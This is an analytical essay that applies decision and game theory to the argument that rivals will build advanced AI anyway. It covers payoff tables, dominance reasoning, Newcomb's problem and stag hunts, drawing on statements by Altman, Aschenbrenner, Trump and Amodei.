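# The argument that rivals will build advanced AI anyway, and what happens to it when rivals respond

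## What the argument says and who makes it

Companies and governments that develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often defend the work by arguing that their rivals will build the technology anyway, so stopping would only leave someone else ahead. Developers make this argument about one another, and American officials make it about China. It matters most to people who think the technology is dangerous, because it gives them a reason to build something they might prefer nobody built.

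"Advanced AI" in these debates usually means either artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence. AGI is AI that can pursue complex goals on its own over long periods and that equals the most competent humans in every cognitive field. Superintelligence would go well beyond that. Here, a company or government "builds" if it works towards such systems as fast as it can, and "holds back" if it deliberately stops or slows down.

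The argument for building has five steps:

1. The rival will either build or hold back.
2. If the rival builds, we do better by building too, because otherwise the rival alone has the technology.
3. If the rival holds back, we still do better by building, because then we alone have it.
4. So we do better by building, whatever the rival does.
5. So we should build.

Someone who is certain that the rival will build needs only step 2. Step 3 covers the chance that this prediction is wrong, so the conclusion no longer depends on a forecast. Proponents usually don't state step 3, perhaps because that would amount to admitting that they would build even if the rival stopped. A developer who sincerely promises to stop if everyone else does has rejected step 3 and needs another argument for building in the meantime.

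### Who has made it

The argument played a part in the founding of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. "I think the answer is almost definitely not," Altman wrote. "If it's going to happen anyway", it seemed good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", named after the American atomic bomb programme, with a nonprofit to hold the technology for the world. Musk replied that the idea was "Probably worth a conversation", and OpenAI's founders announced it that December. The exchange became public through Musk's later lawsuit against Altman. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces it in full, while Musk's lawyers, in the *First Amended Complaint* (2024), quote the sentence about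 Google without the word "anyway".

The rival in that email was Google, an American company that had bought DeepMind, then one of the most advanced AI laboratories, the year before. According to the *First Amended Complaint*, Musk had tried to prevent the sale. One government could have bound both Google and the new laboratory by law, and Altman promised in the email to support all regulation. No legislature can bind both the United States and China, so the argument is harder to answer when the rival is a foreign state.

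Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the argument about China in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner wrote that superintelligence would give its owner a "decisive economic and military advantage" and that "the free world's very survival will be at stake" in the race to AGI. The essay's most quoted line on the subject is "The torch of liberty will not survive Xi getting AGI first." Mark Brakel (2024), writing for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, cited that line to disagree with it and argued that cooperating with China would serve the American national interest better. In the same year, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project-like programme to acquire AGI.

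President Donald Trump gave a shorter version on 13 September 2026, when a reporter asked him whether the AI industry should slow down or accept regulation. The day before, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had urged the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Altman and Musk had publicly agreed. Trump replied that the United States was leading China and "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, Associated Press). He had been more explicit in July, when he said that China had "virtually no controls" on AI and that restrictions at home might mean that "all of a sudden we come in second to China" (*Trump Reveals if He's Looking at AI Controls*, The Daily Signal).

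### Three claims that people run together

The claim that our holding back would change nothing, as in Altman's "almost definitely not", is a claim about causes. Taken literally, it gives no reason to build, because if our choice makes no difference, then building makes no difference either and still costs money. The claim can also be true of one outcome and false of another, so a person who says "it will happen anyway" needs to specify what would stay the same. Even if somebody is certain to build AGI eventually, one laboratory's withdrawal might delay the date or change how much care the remaining laboratories take.

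The argument also needs a motive for building, which comes from the claim that it is better if we build advanced AI than if our rivals do. Altman preferred almost any builder to Google. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that democracies, not authoritarian regimes, "must lead in AI development and deployment". The philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who reconstruct the case for racing before attacking it in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), point out that a country may prefer its own victory because it thinks this would be better for itself or because it thinks this would be better for the world. The second, moral reason also requires evidence that the winner would use its power well. In either case, the preference compares a world in which only we build advanced AI with one in which only they do. A person can hold that preference and still consistently rank a world in which neither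 builds it above both.

The claim that we must be first also assumes that the winner could keep the loser behind for good, since otherwise being second would not be a disaster. Proponents of racing usually expect AGI to confer a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as a lead large enough for complete world domination. In their view, AGI would automate most labour, including scientific work, and the resulting economic and technical superiority would turn into military superiority. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the first country to reach AGI would gain so much. If it didn't, the losers could catch up, and coming second would be a more ordinary setback.

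Even if one accepts that the prize is real, the need to be first is a reason to stay ahead, which does not always require top speed. Aschenbrenner thought a close race was the most dangerous situation, since fear of losing would push each side to drop its precautions. *Situational Awareness* therefore recommends a "healthy lead" for the democracies, to give them a margin for handling the most dangerous period safely. A country with such a margin could use part of it to slow down. Amodei's position in September 2026 was similar. The News International reported the proviso that the United States can slow down only as far as China won't catch up. Trump and Amodei both cited China but drew different conclusions about speed.

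### Acts, states and the payoff table

Decision theory, the study of how to choose well, offers a way to check the five steps. An act is something the chooser can do, and a state is a way the rest of the world might be, whatever the chooser prefers. An outcome is the result of an act in a particular state. Here, two acts (we build, we hold back) and two states (the rival builds, the rival holds back) make four outcomes. A payoff is a number showing where an outcome ranks for one of the parties.

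One act dominates another when it gives a better result in every possible state. Dominance is an attractive basis for a decision because the chooser does not have to estimate how likely each state is.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum made a payoff table showing the situation as advocates of racing see it. In the version here, we choose the row, the rival chooses the column, and each cell lists our payoff first.

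| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **We hold back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **We build** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

We get 0, the worst outcome, if we hold back while the rival builds and gains the decisive advantage. We get 4, the best outcome, if we alone build and gain that advantage. If both build, each gets 2, because each has some chance of winning but the race is hurried and dangerous. If neither builds, each gets 3.

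Building dominates because it gives us more than holding back in both columns. If the rival builds, we get 2 by building and 0 by holding back. If the rival holds back, we get 4 by building and 3 by holding back. Steps 2 to 4 of the argument are therefore correct for anyone with these payoffs.

Only the order of the numbers matters to this result, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against reading much into their size. If the numbers did measure how much better one outcome is than another, a short calculation would show why the likelihood of each state doesn't matter. Let *p* be the probability that the rival builds. The expected payoff is 2*p* + 4(1 − *p*), or 4 − 2*p*, for building and 0 × *p* + 3(1 − *p*), or 3 − 3*p*, for holding back. Building is better by 1 + *p*, which is positive for every value of *p*. An official who thinks China is nearly certain to build and a colleague who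 thinks it is unlikely to would therefore reach the same decision, provided that each uses the same *p* for both rows. This condition is called act–state independence, and it means that our choice does not change which state obtains.

The rival faces the same payoffs, so building dominates for it too. In game theory, an equilibrium is a pair of choices where neither side can gain by changing only its own. The table has exactly one, in which both sides build. If both hold back, either side can raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by building. If only one builds, the other can raise its payoff from 0 to 2 by joining in. If both build, a side that stops alone falls from 2 to 0.

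Yet both would rather have the 3 they get when neither builds than the 2 they get when they race. A game with this structure is called a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects whom the police question separately. Each suspect does better by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and get longer sentences than if both had kept silent. In the same way, a developer can regret the race and still take part in it without contradiction.

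The argument requires the lone builder's 4 to be higher than the 3 for mutual restraint. Fear of the rival can't explain that ranking, because the rival has stopped in both cases, so advocates need another reason to prefer building alone. One possible reason is power over others, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention more. AGI that did what its makers intended could cure diseases and speed up economic growth, and it would be better to have these benefits sooner. Research on making AI safe may also advance only as fast as AI itself, because researchers need capable systems to study and may need their help, in which case waiting would add little safety. Anyone who found these reasons very strong might also rank the race above mutual restraint. Building would still dominate, but there would be no dilemma, because nobody would have reason to regret it. Anyone who thought a lone builder likely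 to lose control of its AI might rank building alone below mutual restraint, and then step 3 would fail.

### Whether the column is given

Even with the payoffs unchanged, the argument depends on treating the rival's conduct as a state, meaning something our choice doesn't affect. Rain is a state in this sense, because carrying an umbrella doesn't change whether it falls. But the columns of this table are the decisions of other people, who may be able to see what we do and may care about it.

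Proponents and critics of racing disagree about whether a rival's conduct depends on what the other country does. In his remark about China's missing controls, Trump treats China's conduct as fixed, whatever the United States does. The technology executive Alvin Wang Graylin, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, summed up the common belief as "if we slow down, China won't", and called it "complete BS". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that racing may be warranted against an opponent who is certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible and argue that a country can influence whether its opponent races.

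The White House has not been consistent about whether rivals will build advanced AI anyway. Superville and Tang report that Trump cited China as a reason to carry on, while David Sacks, co-chairman of a White House advisory council on science and technology, told Amodei and the other executives that they set the pace and could simply agree among themselves not to build superintelligence. Sacks was treating the American companies as responsive rivals, whose conduct depends on what the others do.

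Advocates of an American lead also accept that American actions affect how fast China builds advanced AI. Aschenbrenner expected China to become competitive unless American laboratories greatly improved their security, and Anthropic urged the United States not to make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. Neither position implies that American restraint would produce Chinese restraint, because a government can lack chips and stolen designs and still be just as determined to build.

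The cells of the table we should compare depend on whether our choice affects the rival's, and in which direction. If the rival's choice is fixed, we compare the two cells in a single column, and building is better. If the rival copies us, we choose between 3 for joint restraint and 2 for a race, and holding back is better. But a rival might also see our restraint as an opening and build only when we stop. We would then get 0 for holding back and 4 for building, which makes the case for building stronger than the table first suggested.

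## When a dominance argument is valid

Comparing our payoffs one column at a time is valid only if the rival would stay in the same column whatever we did. Decision theorists have known since the 1960s that dominance reasoning can give absurd advice when this condition fails, and their standard examples show clearly why the condition is needed.

### The missing premise

*Why Take Both Boxes?*, by Spencer and Wells, adapts a case from the philosopher James Joyce. A moviegoer parks her car, and an extortionist promises to leave the windshield alone if she pays $10 and to smash it if she refuses. She has excellent reason to believe the extortionist, and a new windshield would cost her $1,000.

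The moviegoer could reason as follows. When she returns, the windshield will be either intact or broken. In either case, she will be $10 better off for having refused, so she should refuse.

| | Windshield intact | Windshield broken |
|---|---|---|
| **Pay** | −$10 | −$1,010 |
| **Refuse** | $0 | −$1,000 |

Refusing dominates paying, but it is still the wrong choice, because it leads to a loss of $1,000 when paying would have cost $10. Spencer and Wells explain the error. Suppose she refuses and comes back to a broken windshield. Refusing looks cheaper because paying costs $1,010 in the "broken" column. But if she had paid, the windshield would have been intact and she would have lost only $10. She has compared what happened with an outcome that neither choice would have produced.

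The same mistake is possible in the AI race. Suppose we build, the rival follows us, and each side gets 2. The "rival builds" column gives 0 for holding back, so we conclude that we were right to build. But if the rival would have held back had we done so, holding back would have given us 3. Steps 2 and 3 of the argument can therefore both be true without step 4 following from them.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey described the error in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), in a section titled "Dominance, and a Fallacy". His example was nuclear disarmament. War is worse if the countries fighting it have nuclear weapons, and peace is better without them, so a country seems to do better by disarming whether war comes or not. *Commonplaces and Comments 5* (2011) quotes Jeffrey's reply that the reasoning works if we add the premise that war is equally likely "no matter which act is performed". This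 premise is act–state independence. Believers in nuclear deterrence reject it because they think the weapons make war less likely.

Titelbaum assigns numbers to the example in *Decision Theory*. A country is deciding whether to arm and knows that its rival will make the same choice. The last column gives a deterrence supporter's estimate of the chance of war.

| | War | Peace | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|
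| **Arm** | −100 | 0 | 0.1 |
| **Disarm** | −50 | 50 | 0.8 |

Disarming has a payoff 50 higher than arming in both war and peace. But arming has the higher expected payoff because it lowers the probability of war from 0.8 to 0.1. The expected payoff is −100 × 0.1 + 0 × 0.9 = −10 for arming and −50 × 0.8 + 50 × 0.2 = −30 for disarming.

In this example the fallacious argument supports disarming, and correcting it supports keeping the weapons. Advocates of the AI race make the same mistake, but their dominance argument supports building. Showing that independence fails is therefore not enough to support restraint. We also have to find out how the rival's conduct depends on ours.

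A supporter of disarmament could also accept that deterrence works and still defend the dominance argument. Jeffrey allowed for the reply that nuclear weapons make accidental war more likely, by enough to cancel out their deterrence of deliberate war. The dominance argument would then be valid again, because the chance of war would be the same for both acts. With Titelbaum's payoffs, the two effects would not have to cancel out, because disarming is better unless it raises the chance of war by more than 50 percentage points. If accidents raised an armed country's chance of war from 0.1 to anything above 0.3, disarming would be better. So the dominant act can be better even when the chance of war depends on which act is chosen.

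When states depend on acts, we can reason properly in two ways. We can keep the states and give each act its own set of probabilities, as Jeffrey did, or we can redescribe the states so that our choice no longer affects them. Leonard Savage's influential 1950s decision theory required states to be independent of acts. According to Titelbaum, Jeffrey developed a theory without this requirement partly because he doubted that people could always find such states.

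### How strongly the rival must respond

Let *p*₁ be the chance that the rival builds if we build, and *p*₀ the chance that it builds if we hold back. A fixed rival is one for which the two are equal. Let our payoff be *a* when both sides build, *b* when we alone build, *c* when the rival alone builds and *d* when neither does. The expected payoffs are:

- for building, *p*₁*a* + (1 − *p*₁)*b*
- for holding back, *p*₀*c* + (1 − *p*₀)*d*

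The effect of building can be separated into two parts. For the first, suppose we build but the rival behaves as it would have if we had held back, so its chance of building stays at *p*₀. Compared with holding back, we gain *a* − *c* if the rival builds and *b* − *d* if it doesn't, so the expected gain is *p*₀(*a* − *c*) + (1 − *p*₀)(*b* − *d*).

Now let the rival respond. Its chance of building moves from *p*₀ to *p*₁, and to that extent we end up in a race instead of building alone. The difference between those two outcomes is *b* − *a*, so the response costs us (*p*₁ − *p*₀)(*b* − *a*). Building is better exactly when the gain exceeds the cost:

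*p*₀(*a* − *c*) + (1 − *p*₀)(*b* − *d*) > (*p*₁ − *p*₀)(*b* − *a*)

If building dominates, the left side is always positive. If our choice doesn't affect whether the rival builds, the right side is zero and building is better, which is Jeffrey's point. If the rival is more likely to build when we hold back, the right side is negative and building is better by a larger margin. Holding back can be the better choice only if the rival is more likely to build when we do.

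In the payoff table for the AI race, *a* is 2, *b* is 4, *c* is 0 and *d* is 3. The left side is 1 + *p*₀ and the right side is 2(*p*₁ − *p*₀), so holding back is better when *p*₀ is less than (2*p*₁ − 1)/3.

| Chance that the rival builds if we build | Holding back is better if the chance when we hold back is below |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.27 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.13 |
| 0.6 | 0.07 |
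| 0.5 or less | never |

If a rival has a 90% chance of building when we build, building scores 2.2. Holding back scores 2.4 if it reduces that chance to 20%, but only 1.5 if it reduces it to 50%, even though the rival is still plainly responsive. With these payoffs, our restraint has to lower the rival's chance of building by more than 50 percentage points for holding back to score higher. Evidence that China or a competing laboratory responds somewhat is therefore not enough to refute the case for building.

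These thresholds depend on the size of the payoffs as well as their order. Suppose we think a race would be more dangerous and give it 1 instead of 2. The four outcomes keep the same ranking and building still dominates, but now a drop of just over 33 percentage points is enough to justify holding back. With the rival that has a 90% chance of building, restraint would be the better choice if it lowered that chance below about 57%. Suppose instead that we leave the race at 2 and lower the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 2.5, perhaps because we expect great benefits from AI and don't want to wait for them. Then restraint would have to lower the same rival's chance of building from 90% to below 12%.

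Two officials can therefore rank the outcomes identically, agree about how China would respond, and still disagree about what to do. If China's choice didn't depend on theirs, they could use a dominance argument to decide from the ranking alone. When China may respond to their choice, they also need to estimate the size of the payoffs and the likelihood of each response.

Anyone who prefers a race to mutual restraint can ignore the rival's response. If we hold back, our best outcome is mutual restraint, *d*, and if we build, our worst is a race, *a*, assuming that we would rather build alone than race. When *a* is higher than *d*, building is therefore better even against a rival that would copy every move. The response matters only to people who prefer mutual restraint to a race, and the claim that rivals will build anyway was supposed to settle the matter for them.

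An overall forecast of whether a rival will build can hide how the rival responds to us. Suppose an American official is 95% sure that the United States will build, and thinks China has a 90% chance of building if the United States does and a 20% chance if it doesn't. The official's overall forecast that China will build is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.2, or 86.5%. Using this figure for both rows of the table gives 2.27 for building and about 0.4 for holding back, which seems to strongly favor building. With the correct figure in each row, the scores are 2.2 and 2.4, so holding back scores higher. The overall forecast was accurate, but it mostly reflected what China would do if the United States builds. Evidence that a rival is racing now has the same limitation if we are racing too, because it bears on *p*₁ but doesn't settle *p*₀.

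### Response patterns as states

The other repair is to choose states that our act can't change. "The rival builds" isn't such a state if the rival responds to what we do. But the rival may already be disposed to respond in a certain way, and we can use that disposition as the state. With two acts on each side, there are four possible response patterns. The rival may build regardless, never build, copy us, or do the reverse of what we do. It might copy us out of self-interest if the two sides can watch and respond to each other over time. It might do the reverse if it saw our restraint as a chance to win but thought a race against us was hopeless.

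The new table lists only our own payoffs.

| | Builds regardless | Never builds | Copies | Reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **We build** | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| **We hold back** | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The cells contain the same four outcomes with the same payoffs, but the columns now sort them by the rival's disposition instead of its final choice. Holding back is better in the "copies" column, so building no longer dominates.

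This method has a long history in decision theory. David Lewis proposed in 1981 that the states in a decision should be "dependency hypotheses". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* defines a dependency hypothesis as a complete account of how the things a person cares about do and do not depend causally on their present actions. A response pattern is a small piece of such an account. Skyrms (1990) likewise says in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* that Savage's theory gives the right answers once the chooser picks states that the acts do not causally influence.

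A defender of the original argument can restore dominance just by ruling out a rival that copies us, because building is better in each of the table's other three columns. The defender doesn't have to show that the rival ignores us, since building is also better against a rival that responds by doing the opposite of what we do.

If we can't rule out copying, we have to estimate how likely each pattern is. Three sets of estimates show how close the decision can be.

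| Copies | Builds regardless | Never builds | Reverses | Score for building | Score for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20% | 10% | 0% | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| 60% | 30% | 10% | 0% | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| 70% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 2.4 | 2.4 |

With the estimates in the top row, holding back scores 0.7 × 3 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.1 × 3, or 2.4, and building scores 0.7 × 2 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.1 × 4, or 2.2. Moving ten points from "copies" to "builds regardless" makes building score higher, even though a copying rival is still twice as likely as one that builds regardless. If ten points in the top row instead move from "builds regardless" to "reverses", the two choices tie.

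These results agree with the test for *p*₁ and *p*₀, because the patterns determine both numbers. The chance that the rival builds if we build, *p*₁, is the chance that it copies or builds regardless. The chance that it builds if we hold back, *p*₀, is the chance that it builds regardless or reverses. The top row therefore gives a *p*₁ of 0.9 and a *p*₀ of 0.2, as before. The difference *p*₁ − *p*₀ is the chance that the rival copies minus the chance that it reverses.

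Not knowing which way a rival will respond therefore favours building. Suppose we are sure the rival will respond, but think it equally likely to copy our choice or do the reverse. It then has a 50% chance of building whether or not we build. Building has an expected score of 3 and holding back 1.5, the same as against a rival that ignores our choice and tosses a coin. An argument for restraint has to show that rivals tend to copy us, not just that they respond to what we do.

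The patterns are independent of our choice only if we have described the choice fully. Holding back in secret and holding back in public are different choices, because a rival can't copy restraint it doesn't know about. A rival that has to guess whether a laboratory has paused may respond differently if the laboratory announces the pause and lets outsiders check it. If both options are available, each needs its own row, and the table above covers only one of them.

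### Rivals who think alike

A rival's decision can also be correlated with ours without being a response to it. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, we have evidence that the next toss will land heads too, but the first toss has no effect on the second. Two laboratories with similar staff and investors and the same scientific evidence may likewise tend to make the same decision, even if neither knows what the other has decided. So "the chance that the rival builds if we build" can mean either how strongly we should expect the rival to build once we learn that we are building, or how likely our building would make it that the rival builds.

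Philosophers separate the two meanings with a puzzle that Robert Nozick published in 1969 and credited to the physicist William Newcomb. One box visibly contains $1,000. A second box is closed, and we can take either both boxes or only the closed one. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that we would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted that we would take both. Whatever the closed box contains, taking both gives us $1,000 more, so taking both dominates. Yet people who take both nearly always get only $1,000, while people who take only the closed box nearly always get $1,000,000.

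Under evidential decision theory, we judge an act by how good it would be to learn that we had performed it. This means using the probability of each state given the act, which implies that we should take only the closed box. Under causal decision theory, we count only what the act would cause. Our choice can't change what is already in the boxes, so this theory implies that we should take both.

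Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, develop the causal approach by asking what would happen if we performed each act. By their definition, which Dorst gives in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, a state is causally independent of a choice between two acts if it would hold under one act exactly when it would hold under the other. For the AI race, the question is whether the rival would have done the same if we had decided differently.

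Gallow's *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* shows that evidential decision theory can recommend taking only the hidden prize even when the choice and the prediction are weakly correlated. In Gallow's version, the visible prize is $10,000 and the predictor is right only 51% of the time. The expected winnings, given each choice, are $510,000 for taking only the hidden prize and $500,000 for taking both, so evidential decision theory recommends leaving the $10,000 behind. Gallow, who defends a revised causal theory, considers this irrational. The choice is evidence about what the world has already provided, and Gallow thinks a person should ignore that kind of evidence when deciding how to act.

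A prisoner's dilemma is a puzzle of the same kind when the two players are isolated from each other and each knows that the other reasons in the same way. If one cooperates, that is good evidence that the other will too, but it doesn't cause the other to cooperate. *Causal decision theory* (Joyce, 2016) sets out the usual argument for betraying the other player, which rests on the premise that "What you do won't affect what Twin does."

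Suppose two laboratories were twins of this kind, deciding secretly and at the same time whether to build advanced AI, and they made the same choice 90% of the time. Under evidential decision theory, building would score 4 − 2 × 0.9, or 2.2, and holding back would score 3 − 3 × 0.1, or 2.7. Holding back would therefore be the better choice, as it would be with these payoffs whenever the twins matched more than 80% of the time. Under causal decision theory, building would be the better choice however often they matched, because neither laboratory's decision would affect the other's.

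The two theories agree if the rival can see our choice before making its own. Suppose it then copies us 90% of the time. The probabilities are the same as for the twins, but now our choice causes the rival's. Both theories give 2.2 for building and 2.7 for holding back, so the dominance argument fails under both. Joyce (2009) notes that the two kinds of independence often lead to the same decision, because acts usually indicate an outcome only to the extent that they promote or prevent it. Jeffrey's disarmament example works under either theory for this reason. If the other country follows our lead, arming both changes the risk of war and is evidence of that change.

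The distinction still matters when studying real rivals, because a common cause can make their actions correlate. Jeffrey's later text *Decision* discusses the statistician R. A. Fisher's 1959 suggestion that a gene might dispose people both to smoke and to develop lung cancer. With the numbers Jeffrey assigns, smokers who continue have a 9.3% chance of cancer and those who quit have a 2.5% chance. But people with the harmful version of the gene have a 20% chance whether they smoke or not, and people without it have a 1% chance. If Fisher had been right, quitting would have been evidence that a smoker lacked the harmful version, but it would not have reduced the smoker's chance of cancer.

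Cheap computer chips could be a common cause in an AI race, like Fisher's gene. Suppose chips are equally likely to be cheap or scarce, and each side ignores the other and builds with probability 0.9 if chips are cheap and 0.1 if they are scarce. Someone who learned only that we had built would infer that chips were probably cheap, and would put the chance that the rival had built at 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. If they learned instead that we had held back, they would put it at 18%. A historian who looked at many such races would find that the two sides usually made the same choice, and might conclude that they were copying each other. But our holding back would not make chips scarcer, so the rival's chance of building would stay at 50%.

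With the figures of 82% and 18%, holding back has a slightly higher expected payoff than building, 2.46 to 2.36. With the causal figure of 50% in both rows, building has the higher expected payoff, 3 to 1.5. Once we know what chips cost, the theories agree again, because our choice then gives us no further evidence about the rival. If chips are cheap, the rival has a 90% chance of building whether or not we build, and both theories recommend building.

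Some defenders of evidential decision theory think this happens in nearly every real decision. People usually know which way they are leaning before they choose, and that knowledge may already give them any evidence the choice would provide. Gallow objects that people don't always know their own beliefs and desires, or how these will determine what they do. Jeffrey doubts that Newcomb's puzzle describes a genuine decision. He suggests that a smoker who believes Fisher's hypothesis is trying to find out what the gene has already determined. Governments and companies deliberate with more people and records than a single smoker, but they too can misjudge what they are about to do.

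Spencer and Wells go further and argue that dominance can fail even when the chooser knows that the states are causally independent of the act. In their example, a predictor wants to frustrate us. We can take an envelope containing $40 or one of two closed boxes, which together contain $100. If the predictor expected us to take one box, it put all the money in the other. If it expected us to take the envelope, it put $50 in each box. The boxes hold $50 on average, so at least one must have a higher causal expected value than the envelope. But whichever box we choose is probably empty, so Spencer and Wells conclude that taking the envelope is the only rational choice. Gallow also accepts that a causally dominated act can be rational, but only in "esoteric cases". A predictor that forecasts our choices this well and always tries to frustrate them is a poor model of a rival deciding whether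 to build AI.

Ordinary forecasting is more relevant, because a rival may have to commit money to data centres years before it can see what we do. If it bases that decision on a forecast of our conduct, the decision is already fixed by the time we choose, like the money in Newcomb's closed box. Causal decision theory then recommends building. But our reputation and public policy came earlier and could have influenced the forecast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that causal decision theorists can make a similar concession about Newcomb's puzzle, that it is rational to become the kind of person who takes only one box, even though taking only one box is irrational once the prediction has been made. A government whose rival plans ahead in this way first sets a policy and later decides whether to build, and the rival may respond to the policy even though it can't respond to the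 final decision.

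## Models of a single choice to build or hold back

Even against a rival whose choice is fixed, step 3 of the argument fails if a lone builder is too likely to lose control of its AI, because the catastrophe would harm the builder along with everyone else.

### Adding a shared catastrophe

A simple model shows how large the danger has to be. Two rivals each decide once whether to build, without seeing the other's decision. Compared with a world in which neither builds, a side gains *W* if it wins, loses *L* if its rival wins and loses *D* in a catastrophe. Whoever finishes first has a chance *r* of losing control of the AI, which would be a catastrophe for both sides. If both build, each is equally likely to finish first.

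| Outcome | Our expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 |
| We build alone | (1 − *r*)*W* − *rD* |
| Both build | (1 − *r*)(*W* − *L*)/2 − *rD* |
| The rival builds alone | −(1 − *r*)*L* − *rD* |

If the rival builds, we always do better by building too, because the danger, *rD*, is the same either way and building gives us a chance of winning. If the rival holds back, we do worse by building when *rD* is greater than (1 − *r*)*W*, that is, when *r* is greater than *W*/(*W* + *D*).

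Below that threshold, building is each side's better choice regardless of what the other does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma as long as losing is at least as bad as winning is good. Above it, each side prefers to hold back if the other does and to build if the other builds. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only by working together but can each catch a hare alone. A stag hunt has two equilibria, one where both sides hold back and one where both build. In either one, neither side gains by changing its choice alone.

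| How many times worse a catastrophe is than winning is good | Chance of catastrophe above which the game is a stag hunt |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 20% |
| 9 | 10% |
| 19 | 5% |
| 99 | 1% |

The threshold doesn't depend on *L*, the harm from losing. Fear of a Chinese victory is a reason to build if China might build, but not if China has stopped, so greater fear can't turn a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma.

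Suppose winning has a payoff of 1, losing −1 and a catastrophe −9, and the chance of a catastrophe is 20%, which is above the 10% threshold. Our payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **We hold back** | 0, 0 | −2.6, −1 |
| **We build** | −1, −2.6 | −1.8, −1.8 |

Building alone now leaves us 1 worse off than mutual restraint. But if the rival builds, holding back leaves us 0.8 worse off than building would. The decision therefore depends on the probability *q* that the rival holds back. Holding back has an expected payoff of −2.6(1 − *q*), and building has −*q* − 1.8(1 − *q*). Holding back is better when *q* is greater than 0.8(1 − *q*), so we should hold back if we are more than about 44% sure that the rival will. This assumes that our choice doesn't affect the rival's. If it might, we need a separate probability for each row, as before.

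The required confidence falls quickly as the danger grows. With the same values for winning, losing and catastrophe, it is (1 − *r*)/9*r*.

| Chance of catastrophe | How sure we must be that the rival will hold back |
|---|---|
| 12% | 81% |
| 15% | 63% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 30% | 26% |
| 50% | 11% |

So a country whose situation has just become a stag hunt may still have good reason to build. At 12% it would prefer mutual restraint to building alone, but it would have to be very sure that its rival would hold back before it stopped. Fear of losing has a similar effect. If we thought losing was as bad as the catastrophe, so that *L* was also 9, the 44% in the example would become 80%.

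We also can't tell which game two countries are playing just by watching them race. In both the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma, it is an equilibrium for the two countries to build, and countries can misjudge their own interests.

### Where the danger enters the payoffs

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) of RAND, an American policy research organisation, found the same two games in a model of two countries that choose how fast to develop AGI. They assume that exactly one country will develop it first. That country receives a benefit, *A*, and the other receives a smaller benefit, *B*, from adopting the technology later. Each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated pace that puts less effort into reducing risk. If only one accelerates, the other has a chance *x*, less than one half, of finishing first.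 If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by *c* to reflect the added danger of loss of control, misuse or war.

A country that accelerates alone raises its expected benefit by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If this is more than *c*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less, the game is a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.25. Each country expects 6 if both keep to the baseline, and accelerating alone would raise this to 8 before subtracting *c* for the danger. If *c* is 1, acceleration is dominant, but if *c* is 3, a country does better to keep to the baseline when its rival does. Abraham and colleagues put no figures on the benefits or the danger, so the model doesn't show that the real race is a prisoner's dilemma, despite the report's title.

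Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum go from one game to the other by revising the racing advocates' payoff table three times.

| | Both hold back | We build alone | Both build | We hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing advocates' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Adding the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Doubting the winner's advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

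Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff for a race from 2 to 1 because solving the technical problem of control would still leave several dangers. Someone could misuse an obedient AGI, a country losing the race could start a war, and competition could lead people to gradually hand over power to AI. They lower the payoff for building alone from 4 to 3 because the loser might steal the winner's model or sabotage its data centres, and because rapid progress might leave no human in control of the result. They raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5 because cooperating countries could also share safety research and reduce the risk of war.

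The first change leaves building dominant, because the four outcomes keep their order. The second produces a tie at 3 if the rival holds back, so building is no longer always better, though it is never worse. Only the last change produces a stag hunt, and it would do so even if the racing advocates' other payoffs were kept, because 5 is more than 4. Someone who accepted everything Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say about the dangers of a race, but expected little from cooperation, could still think that building was at least as good as holding back, whatever the rival did.

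In the simple model, by contrast, the danger is as great when one side builds alone as it is in a race, so a high enough chance of catastrophe changes the game even if cooperation brings no extra benefit. The disagreement is about whether the catastrophe comes from the technology itself or from rushing to build it. If a lone builder could build slowly and safely, the dangers of a race would be a reason to regret racing but would not refute step 3.

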